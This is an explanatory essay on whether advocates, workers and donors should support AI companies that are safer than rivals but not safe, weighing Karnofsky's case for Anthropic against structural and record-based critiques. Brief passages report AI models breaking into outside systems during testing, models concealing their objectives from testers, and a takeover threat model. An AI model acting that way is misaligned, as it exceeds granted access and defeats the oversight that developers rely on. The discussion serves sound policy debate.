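# Whether to Support AI Companies That Are Safer Than Their Rivals but Not Safe

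## What it means to support a better-than-average AI company

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and some of them take more care over safety than the rest. Advocates, donors, workers, customers and lawmakers who worry about those systems have to decide whether to help the more careful companies, oppose them along with their rivals, or help them only in some cases.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents this choice most clearly. In July 2026 it ranked first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices. (Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, is an early investor in Anthropic, though a panel of seven outside experts sets the grades.) Three months later, in a prospectus of roughly 300 pages, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or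 existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Should someone who takes that estimate seriously help Anthropic?

*AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (Business Today, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so careful developers ought to be among the leaders. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, came to the opposite view. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he quit in September 2026 and urged researchers at AI companies to think about whether to keep their heads down. Coxon granted that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes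 better than OpenAI's do, but objected that they were racing anyway. The two sides can therefore agree that Anthropic is the better company and still disagree about whether to support it.

### The companies, the race and the danger

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it does well on vast quantities of text and practice tasks. Developers choose the process and the tests, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and it can surprise them.

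These companies compete for customers, researchers and capital. The sums are unusually large. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares could list at a valuation close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. A company that falls behind may also find it harder to catch up than in other industries, because AI models now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic claims in its prospectus that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems.

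Fear that a worse company will win adds to the pressure. William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* says a company is racing when it does something it would otherwise consider harmful, on the grounds that the world is better off if it wins than if a rival does. By that definition, a conscientious company can race as hard as a reckless one, partly because it thinks well of itself. Not everyone accepts that the companies are reluctant to race. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, which gives him a large financial stake. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that many of the players do not believe in the risks and would be delighted to see a careful competitor drop out.

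The usual argument for expecting a catastrophe begins with companies giving AI systems more freedom to act without supervision. Nobody has a dependable way to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem that researchers call alignment. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that they have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Testing may miss a failure because, as Anthropic told investors, models have become better at concealing their objectives. If AI systems then take over AI research, they could become more capable than the people checking them. A system with the wrong goals and more skill than its overseers might disempower or kill people, leaving no chance to try again. People could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to make biological weapons or seize power.

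The early steps have the most evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, during testing, and Anthropic has reported Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The later steps are forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%, but he also says that the risk from current models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These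 figures are informed guesses, since nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

The companies' main written response is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and saw its framework being developed. It covered cyberattacks, persuasion, uncontrolled autonomous action and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it assigned each a level of risk. At the top level, "Critical", a model could endanger humanity, for instance by running AI research without people and setting off a runaway cycle of improvement. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was at that level. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and the company promised to hold back models at the top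 two levels unless it could reduce the risk. The chief executive kept the final decision on whether it had done so, and could overrule the internal advisory group. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to take that power away from its leadership.

A promise of this kind is a voluntary commitment, which no law requires and the company can withdraw. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that several companies have already weakened their commitments.

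### Forms of support

Support here means anything that helps a company, and it comes in at least six forms.

- Praise makes it easier for a company to recruit staff and win over officials.
- Custom brings revenue.
- Investment pays for the computers on which the company trains its next model.
- Employment supplies skill, and some of the employee's good name goes with it.
- Political backing can get a company the laws it wants, or protect it from a hostile government.
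- Silence, the holding back of criticism, spares it the loss of any of these.

Different forms of support do different things, so a person can give one and refuse another without contradiction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a detailed example in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He took a job helping to design Claude's character, even though he wrote that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet. He joined because of the work he could do there. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he says his decision doesn't depend on this, since a person can do useful safety work inside an institution whose overall effect is bad. He supports the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence and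 does not consider himself obliged to defend his employer.

People can also back a company politically without supporting it in other ways. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A civil liberties lawyer could take Anthropic's side in that dispute and still advise a younger colleague not to work there.

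In practice, these forms of support overlap. Carlsmith admits that outsiders will read his job as a sign of trust in Anthropic, and that they will be partly right, since he would be less comfortable at certain competitors. He has also decided, for now, to accept shares in the company, so he will lose money if it gives up profit for safety. He calls this a real conflict of interest and has said he may later give the shares up. OpenAI used contracts to tie employment to silence. Saunders describes agreements under which departing employees stood to lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI moved to undo the arrangement after it became public. Saunders himself praised the promise on dangerous models but still resigned.

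### Three standards of judgement

"Better" can mean better than rivals or better than last year, and neither means safe enough in absolute terms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 1.76 on a scale where 2.0 is a C, which placed it third among seven companies. A year later it scored 2.01 and placed third among nine, though part of the rise may come from the institute's change from 30 indicators to 37. Even if the whole rise reflects real improvement, the company is still far from safe enough. Its 2026 grade on existential safety, the part of the index that deals with preventing a catastrophe, was a D, and the reviewers called the whole industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

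Different decisions call for different standards. An engineer with two job offers needs to know which employer is more careful. An advocate who asked a company for a change needs to know whether the company made it. Neither fact settles whether anyone should be building the technology, since the safest of nine unsafe companies is still unsafe. Much of the dispute over Anthropic comes from people answering one of these questions as if it were another. When Coxon resigned and said that the company was not acting responsibly, a spokesperson replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which could be true even if Coxon was right.

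The absolute standard is also the hardest to define. Saunders, discussing the fear that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. The bottom of Amodei's range is 10%, a hundred times that. The figures measure different things, since Saunders was considering a single decision and Amodei the whole course of AI. But even if the industry cut the risk from 10% to 1%, which would be an enormous achievement, it would still be ten times the level Saunders suggests was probably too high.

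Whether a company is safer than its rivals depends on which harms count. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic has fallen short from the start because it focused on hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of present harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* includes her criticism alongside examples of Claude's misuse in fraud and in the theft of Mexican government data. Someone who shares her priorities may refuse to support Anthropic without holding any view about extinction.

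### How the question arose

People who worried about AI early on helped start the companies they now worry about. Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Tallinn, who had made his fortune from Skype, invested in it and sat on its board. He said years later, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Google bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to build AI safely, and it competed with DeepMind.

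In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the foundation expected the partnership to matter more than the money, since it would let the foundation influence OpenAI's approach to safety. The foundation also thought that if transformative AI came within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI hardly needed the money and instead gained the foundation's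 public backing for its claim to be a safety venture.

Amodei and others from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They had left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested, as Clifford noted in his newsletter when the company launched. (Clifford has since taken a job at Anthropic.) Tallinn was glad to see a company focused on safety, but even then he worried that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up.

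By 2022 the AI safety movement's friendliness with AI companies had begun to look odd. In August of that year Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in the movement, asked them to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one community that went to the same parties. He wrote that the question he got most often on the subject was why the movement did not oppose AI companies. He defended the alliance, arguing that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies that responded to shame and pass the lead to firms such as Facebook that cared less. The movement would also risk losing the companies' well-funded safety teams and the goodwill of AI researchers in general. He found the case for breaking with the companies "pretty slim". In December, by contrast, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who expect someone to build a machine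 that destroys humanity should at least consider trying to prevent its construction, and not only hurry to build a safer one first.

In 2023 Anthropic and other companies Tallinn had funded did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other AI company he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing this work.

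The argument has since spread to the companies themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic says it favours a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases together, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone.

Some people would encourage the better companies because they think powerful AI is coming anyway, and that a careful company at the frontier can reduce the danger and lead its rivals to become safer too, in a "race to the top". Others think no AI company deserves trust or help, because all of them are building something they cannot control and a good reputation only makes that easier. A third group would support companies' good actions and oppose their bad ones, while putting most of their effort into laws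 that bind every company.

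## The case for encouraging the better companies

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest defence of helping the more careful companies in his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He works at Anthropic, advising on how to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated that Karnofsky and his wife, who is Anthropic's president, hold a stake in the company worth tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. The largest donor to 80,000 Hours is Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to run. He called the worry about bias legitimate and told listeners to check whether his arguments made sense instead of trusting him.

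He makes this case even though he gave humanity a score close to zero out of ten when Wiblin asked how well it was handling AI. He said that if everyone shared his views, the world would probably pause AI development and let a company continue only after it had made a strong case that continuing was safe. But he doesn't expect the world to do that soon, and he thinks some ways of reducing the danger are open only to a company that can compete at the frontier. Anyone who wants the danger reduced in those ways has a reason to want a careful company to succeed.

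### What a careful company can do at the frontier

Karnofsky is most excited by the idea that a careful company could take a safety measure and keep improving it until the burden is small enough that rivals will copy it. Most safety measures carry a "safety tax", meaning that they cost money, slow the company down or make the product worse. Few companies will volunteer for a large burden while competing with rivals. Karnofsky compares the problem to replacing coal with solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete on its own merits.

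His main example is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Users can often "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that the model gives help its developers trained it to refuse. Anthropic uses the filters to stop people from jailbreaking its models to get help with chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky describes how much work remained after the research was done. Staff had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and make them cheap to run. They also had to deal with complaints about blocked harmless questions, decide which customers deserved an exemption, and get partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same filters. A rival that copies the result can skip some of this trial and error. Karnofsky isn't sure the project deserved all the effort it received, but he believes Anthropic would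 not have made its models so hard to jailbreak on these subjects without pressure from something like its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Karnofsky's best evidence that AI companies copy one another is the industry-wide spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He concedes that some people regard it as a commercial innovation because it also makes models more useful. This weakens the example, since companies might well have adopted it for that reason without a careful rival to show them how. A safety measure that is burdensome and doesn't help sell the product will spread more slowly, if at all. Karnofsky's answer is to make such measures less burdensome, and to hope that regulators will later require what companies have already shown to be practical.

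A careful company can also put pressure on its rivals by competing for staff. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to accept the safety tax, the competitive disadvantage that comes with taking precautions. Their talent gives the company some slack to use on safety, which attracts more people like them. A rival that keeps losing candidates then has to become more responsible to win them back, and it may come up with measures that Anthropic hadn't thought of. Wiblin raised xAI as a possible counterexample. Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's AI company, had recently begun calling itself Hitler. Despite the press coverage, Wiblin didn't know whether anyone had quit over it, and xAI was apparently still hiring. Karnofsky replied that xAI does take some precautions and that some companies will always be worse than others. That is fair, but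 it means that recruiting puts the least pressure on the companies that most need it, because their recruits don't much mind poor safety practices.

Karnofsky also hopes that a frontier company can tell the world what advanced models do, which would help even if no rival followed suit. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, lets it describe broad trends in how people use Claude while protecting customers' privacy. He thinks such knowledge could matter a great deal after an accident. Many customers use AI under agreements that require the company to delete every exchange, so investigators might never learn that an AI system had caused a disaster. In that case, the disaster might not prompt the government action that people often expect. Outside groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, also inform the public, and they have no product to sell. But they depend on the companies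 for access to models used only internally. The risk reports that Anthropic promised in February 2026 are supposed to cover those models too.

Two of these three mechanisms work only if other companies respond. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company might decide the outcome, however careful the others were. Karnofsky agreed that this would be largely true if only Anthropic adopted its measures. He hopes that several leading companies will adopt them, and that their AI systems will then have enough resources to contain the dangerous ones.

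### Why leaving the race would achieve little

Many people who fear advanced AI think a careful company would do more good by leaving the race. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each does better for itself by continuing, whatever the others do. If they are right, a company that races is part of the problem even if its intentions are good.

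Karnofsky accepts the moral rule behind this criticism. The rule is that when everyone wishes everyone would stop doing something, such as littering, people should act as they would want others like them to act. He argues in four steps that AI companies are not in that situation.

1. Many competitors don't want to slow down. Besides those who don't believe in the danger, some may think that a 10% chance of destroying the world is a fair price for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.
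2. If a careful company left, these competitors would take up the available capital and much of the talent.
3. AI progress would therefore slow only slightly, mainly because some skilled people would have stopped working on it.
4. The world would also lose the safety work that only a frontier company can do, and this loss would outweigh the small delay.

A critic can answer that we should consider what would happen if everyone like Karnofsky left, rather than the departure of one company. Karnofsky imagines that every person who thinks AI is extremely dangerous refuses to go near an AI company. He still expects only a slight slowdown, and a worse world overall. Some decision theorists hold that people should choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Karnofsky says that even this principle gives him no reason to leave, because his competitors don't reason as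 he does, so his choice is almost no evidence of what they will choose.

Wiblin pressed Karnofsky on whether restraint by one company might have led the others to hold back around 2019, when the field was much smaller and the people running OpenAI and DeepMind were more worried than most of those who came later. Karnofsky granted that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have caused a longer delay, though still a moderate one. He also thinks the delay would have been less useful, because safety researchers had no capable models to study and would have done little with the extra time. This reply is weaker than his argument about the present, because he comes close to conceding that careful people helped create the race that they now say nobody can stop by leaving.

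The argument depends mostly on its first step, and events in September 2026 provided a rough test of it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed the same day. Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that he would have "egg on my face" if his rivals turned out to secretly want a slowdown, and Musk was the first person he named whose wanting one would surprise him.

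However, the endorsements required no sacrifice. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that their proposals depended on cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation. Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma would wait for one another in this way, but so would companies that had no intention of slowing down.

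Even if the critics are right that the race is a coordination problem, at least among American companies, that alone is no reason for the careful company to leave. An agreement to slow down has to include the companies that are ahead, and an essay by the head of one of them prompted the others to speak up. But Karnofsky's defence of racing would become much weaker, because a company could no longer say its rivals would race regardless. It would have to show that it is working hard for a joint slowdown and will keep to one. China is a further complication, since Berkowitz saw no similar change of attitude there, and Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

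In February 2026, Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* repeated his argument against stopping alone. He led that month's revision of Anthropic's safety framework, which dropped the company's implied promise to pause by itself if it could not make its models safe enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's own reasoning: if it paused alone, less responsible developers might take the lead and Anthropic might lose its ability to do safety research.

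A company that quits could still try to influence others by announcing that it had stopped because the technology was too dangerous. Karnofsky thinks this might one day be the right move, but he worries that the evidence would be too murky to convince anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses when the evidence is this unclear, he says, will seem to be crying wolf. But speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he told 80,000 Hours that he would want no further part in building a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to.

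### Gaining from a company without trusting it

Wiblin said that many people feel duped by OpenAI, which by his estimate had lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises, and asked why they should believe Anthropic. Karnofsky answered that they don't have to. A filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon works whatever its makers' motives. People outside the companies can study the published research, press other developers to adopt it and ask lawmakers to require it without judging anyone's character.

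People deciding whether to work for a company or invest in it do need a view of it. Karnofsky advises them not to base that view on any single pledge or governance mechanism, because circumstances change and a promise that looked wise may turn out to be a mistake. He would show a recruit a list of 20 things that Anthropic has done more responsibly than its competitors, and ask the recruit to judge them together. He gives more weight to how a company's leaders have made decisions than to how they talk. The company should be compared with others that are trying to succeed, since none of them will behave like a charity. He thinks an outsider can make this judgment from the public record, though he admits that knowing Anthropic's founders extremely well gives him an advantage.

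This is sensible advice about people and institutions in general, but it lets a person who already likes the company excuse one disappointment after another. Anyone can check whether a company has broken a specific promise, but no single failure settles a judgement of its whole record. The list of 20 also comes from someone who wants the recruit to say yes. A recruit who takes the advice seriously would need to list what the company has done badly as well, and decide in advance what would change their mind.

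### Credit as an incentive

A company that strengthens its safeguards bears the cost itself. If critics then treat it like a company that has done nothing, it gets no return, and the people inside who argued for the safeguards will find it harder to win the next argument. In 2022, Scott Alexander warned on the same reasoning that shame would mainly hurt the companies that respond to it.

Karnofsky expects safer companies to be rewarded largely through hiring. He says press coverage of companies' precautions affects how employees feel about their employers, so a company with a better reputation attracts better people. He is somewhat encouraged by campaigns for cage-free eggs, which won changes from food companies by asking for things that cost little. He describes the aim of such work as making the situation better without expecting to make it good.

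Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that critics should judge a company's safety framework less by whether it meets an absolute standard of rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether the company eventually answers the questions it had left open. He thought the realistic alternative to a rough policy was to put off managing the risks until people understood them better, which could take decades.

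His experience at Anthropic shows what happens when a company stands to lose by being honest. Under its earlier framework, the company would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds of danger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he disliked having to judge the models under those conditions. Outside critics can create a similar problem, because a company will admit less if it suffers more for admitting a danger than its rivals do for keeping quiet.

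The argument supports giving companies credit for particular improvements, but not general loyalty. Praise or blame that a company receives however it behaves gives it no reason to improve. Credit also has to depend on the quality of the work, and Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in Anthropic's new framework forces its risk reports to be good. He is counting on outsiders to compare companies' reports and notice which are thin. He adds that the pressure this creates will depend on how worried people are about AI in general.

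### Where safety-minded people should work

Karnofsky's advice on jobs follows the same reasoning. He tentatively suggested to 80,000 Hours that of every ten highly talented recruits who care a lot about safety, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should go where such people are scarce. He was responding to a view Wiblin put to him, that a person worried about AI should join the most reckless company they can bear because one careful person would make the biggest difference there.

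One of his reasons is that people tend to do better work among colleagues who share their aims. Another is that if more than half of the best safety-minded candidates chose the worst companies, a poor reputation would help a company hire, and companies would be under pressure to get worse. He has also noticed that when a company's safety staff leave, it moves other employees into their jobs, so a person who joins a reckless company to work on safety may only save it from having to reassign someone. Finally, people who have joined reckless companies for this purpose seem to him to have ended up more disappointed than those who chose careful ones.

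He takes the opposing view seriously and mentions an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on how much ten people inside a careless company could achieve. Wiblin suggested ensuring that every frontier company has at least a few such people before the rest go wherever they will thrive. The two proposals are compatible, and Wiblin's makes clear what the one or two in ten are for.

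Karnofsky's proportions are a guess, and under them most of this talent would go to the sort of company he works for. But he doesn't tell everyone to join Anthropic. He says non-profit groups can offer a neutrality that no company has, and that he chose Anthropic partly because his marriage meant nobody would have seen him as neutral anywhere. He thinks most people should choose by personal fit when jobs look about equally useful.

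### What Karnofsky concedes

In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky thought that helping AI companies could plausibly do a lot of good, but he called it the trickiest item on his list of ways to reduce the risk, and the one with the greatest potential for harm. A company can do almost unlimited damage, he wrote, and until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, its leaders can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now to do good later. Anyone who helps a company stay in the race therefore needs to judge its leaders well, and he thought outsiders had no reliable way to do that.

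Given that warning, his later remark that nobody needs to trust an AI company holds only in some cases. A researcher can use Anthropic's published methods without trusting the company, but an engineer who makes its next model more capable has to trust its leadership to use that model well.

His 2023 case also included the condition that a careful company release nothing more advanced than its rivals had already released. He thought such a company could avoid speeding up the race much and still make large profits. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that many people considered Anthropic's models the best in the world, and he counted this in the company's favour. A company in the lead has more influence over its rivals, but it can no longer say that it is only keeping up with them, as his earlier condition required.

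Karnofsky also does not promise that the balance between safety and competition will last. A few years earlier he had doubted that any company could stay at the frontier while putting safety first, and Anthropic pleasantly surprised him. When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might eventually use up all the company's resources, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility" and said that people could then change what they were doing. That may be hard for employees with valuable shares or customers who have built their businesses on Claude.

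He expects voluntary action to reduce the danger but not to make it small, even if everything goes well. He told Wiblin that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy playing an important part, because real assurance would require companies to stop racing and follow the same rules. He repeated the point when Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, writing that policies like it could make people safer but had never been able to make the risk very low on their own.

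## The case that no AI company should be trusted or supported

Karnofsky concedes that voluntary action can't make the risk low, but he still thinks a careful company is worth helping. Other people agree about the risk and conclude that nobody should help any of these companies. Some think business pressure will override any founder's good intentions, and some distrust Anthropic because of its record. Others would object even to a company they trusted, because they believe that it has no right to put everyone in danger or that nobody knows how to build superintelligence without getting everyone killed.

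### What investors and competitors reward

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) is willing to believe that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but argues that his concern about AI "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he called for a slower pace in September 2026 while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf expects profit to determine how any new technology develops unless regulation changes what is profitable.

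An AI company can come to put growth ahead of safety even if its founders remain sincere. Training a frontier model takes more computing power than founders can buy themselves, so they turn to investors or a large technology company, and both expect growth in return. DeepMind sold itself to Google, OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft, and Anthropic took billions of dollars from Amazon. Employees receive part of their pay in shares, so they have the same interest in growth. If one company chooses to grow slowly, its rivals can outbid it for chips and researchers until it is no longer at the frontier. The companies still there ten years later will be the ones that chose growth, whatever their founders intended.

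OpenAI is the main test of this argument, because its founders tried to design a company that could resist the pressure. It began as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investment, but it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and left the non-profit's board in charge, with a duty to the mission rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

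Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded that self-governance can't reliably withstand profit incentives and that governments have to regulate. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected their account. They pointed to an outside law firm's review, which found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. Their reply addresses the board's motives but doesn't explain why a board with full legal authority to remove its chief executive could not make the removal last.

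In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to choose the board. Under terms agreed with California's attorney general, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI's defenders can therefore argue that the non-profit never gave up control.

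But the Foundation now has a great deal to lose if OpenAI slows down. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which it gave away about $41 million. Every charitable project it hopes to pay for depends on OpenAI's share price. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Catherine Bracy (2026) points out that a special "Class N" share lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells its whole stake, and she wants the federal securities regulator to get involved. Selling would remove the conflict of interest, but the Foundation would still have control only on paper, as the board did in 2023.

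Amodei has described the same pressure at Anthropic. In a memo to staff that leaked in 2025, he explained why he was seeking money from the Gulf states despite his misgivings. He admitted that investors who might invest more later gain some soft power over a company, and he proposed to take what money he could get without conditions and hold firm if they asked for more. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* points out that he gave no specific incident.

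The companies have nevertheless made some choices that the structural argument would not predict. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he disclosed a delay to training. Anthropic also refused the government's terms in February 2026 and lost federal business as a result. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reports that Altman put the listing on hold in September, saying that safety and alignment should come first. That decision fits a little awkwardly with Karpf's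 view, since Altman is the chief executive he trusts less.

So leading companies have some room to be cautious. But both companies were still at the frontier afterwards, and nobody has yet seen what either would do if caution meant falling behind it. The structural argument is a prediction about that case, and OpenAI in 2023 is the closest we have to a test of it.

### The charges against Anthropic

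Anthropic's supporters could answer that its founders are an exception. Critics inside the AI safety movement have spent years gathering evidence that they aren't, though some of the charges are much better documented than others.

Part of the case against trusting Anthropic concerns the years before it existed. Dario Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a January 2020 paper that he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write, showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. GPT-3, which followed that year, was about 1,500 times the size of OpenAI's first GPT model. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Amodei insisted on using ten thousand advanced chips at once when colleagues wanted to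 go more gradually. He hoped to get well ahead and use the lead to make the models safe before anyone released them. OpenAI instead sold access to GPT-3 within months.

The founders' part in this work is a matter of public record, but how much it sped up AI development is uncertain. Critics guess that a product like ChatGPT came at least a few years early, and they point out that Google, which had invented the underlying technique, made language models an emergency priority only after ChatGPT succeeded. But Google had the staff and computers to develop a similar product, and might soon have done so anyway.

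A second charge is that Anthropic broke a promise to stay behind the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, believed after his dealings with Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the state of the art. At least one outsider who talked to Amodei in 2022 similarly understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only the second-best. Anthropic's early conduct was consistent with this. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but held it back, and in 2023 it said it had waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its peers on most common tests. Some employees have since said that staying behind was a priority at the time but never a commitment.

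Anthropic's change in behaviour is well documented, but the evidence for the promise is people's memories of private conversations. Even on the kinder reading, a founder raising money for a dangerous technology left a major investor with the wrong idea about his central policy, which gives outsiders reason to discount his other reassurances.

Critics of Anthropic's governance focus on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its board. They object that the Trust was slow to fill seats, and that it chose Jay Kreps, who co-founded the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Both men know how to build large technology companies but weren't known for work on AI safety. Critics suspect that Anthropic's management has as much say over appointments as the trustees do, though this is an inference, unlike the appointments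 themselves, which are public. Defenders reply that the Trust's legal powers are real and that it was right to take its time. Nobody will know how strong the Trust is until it tries to overrule the company, as was the case with OpenAI's old board.

The best-documented charge is that some of Anthropic's severance agreements forbade departing employees to criticise the company or to reveal that they had agreed not to. Anthropic began removing these terms only after OpenAI's similar contracts caused a scandal in 2024. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made Anthropic's practice public that July. In response, the co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the terms conflicted with the company's mission and released people from them. He also said that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his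 had explicitly forbidden it.

The critics add that Anthropic has weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy and lobbied against strong safety bills. They think the pattern is more telling than any single example, because every change they see helps the company compete. If Anthropic's leaders were learning as they went, the critics would expect some changes of mind to tighten the constraints on the company and others to loosen them.

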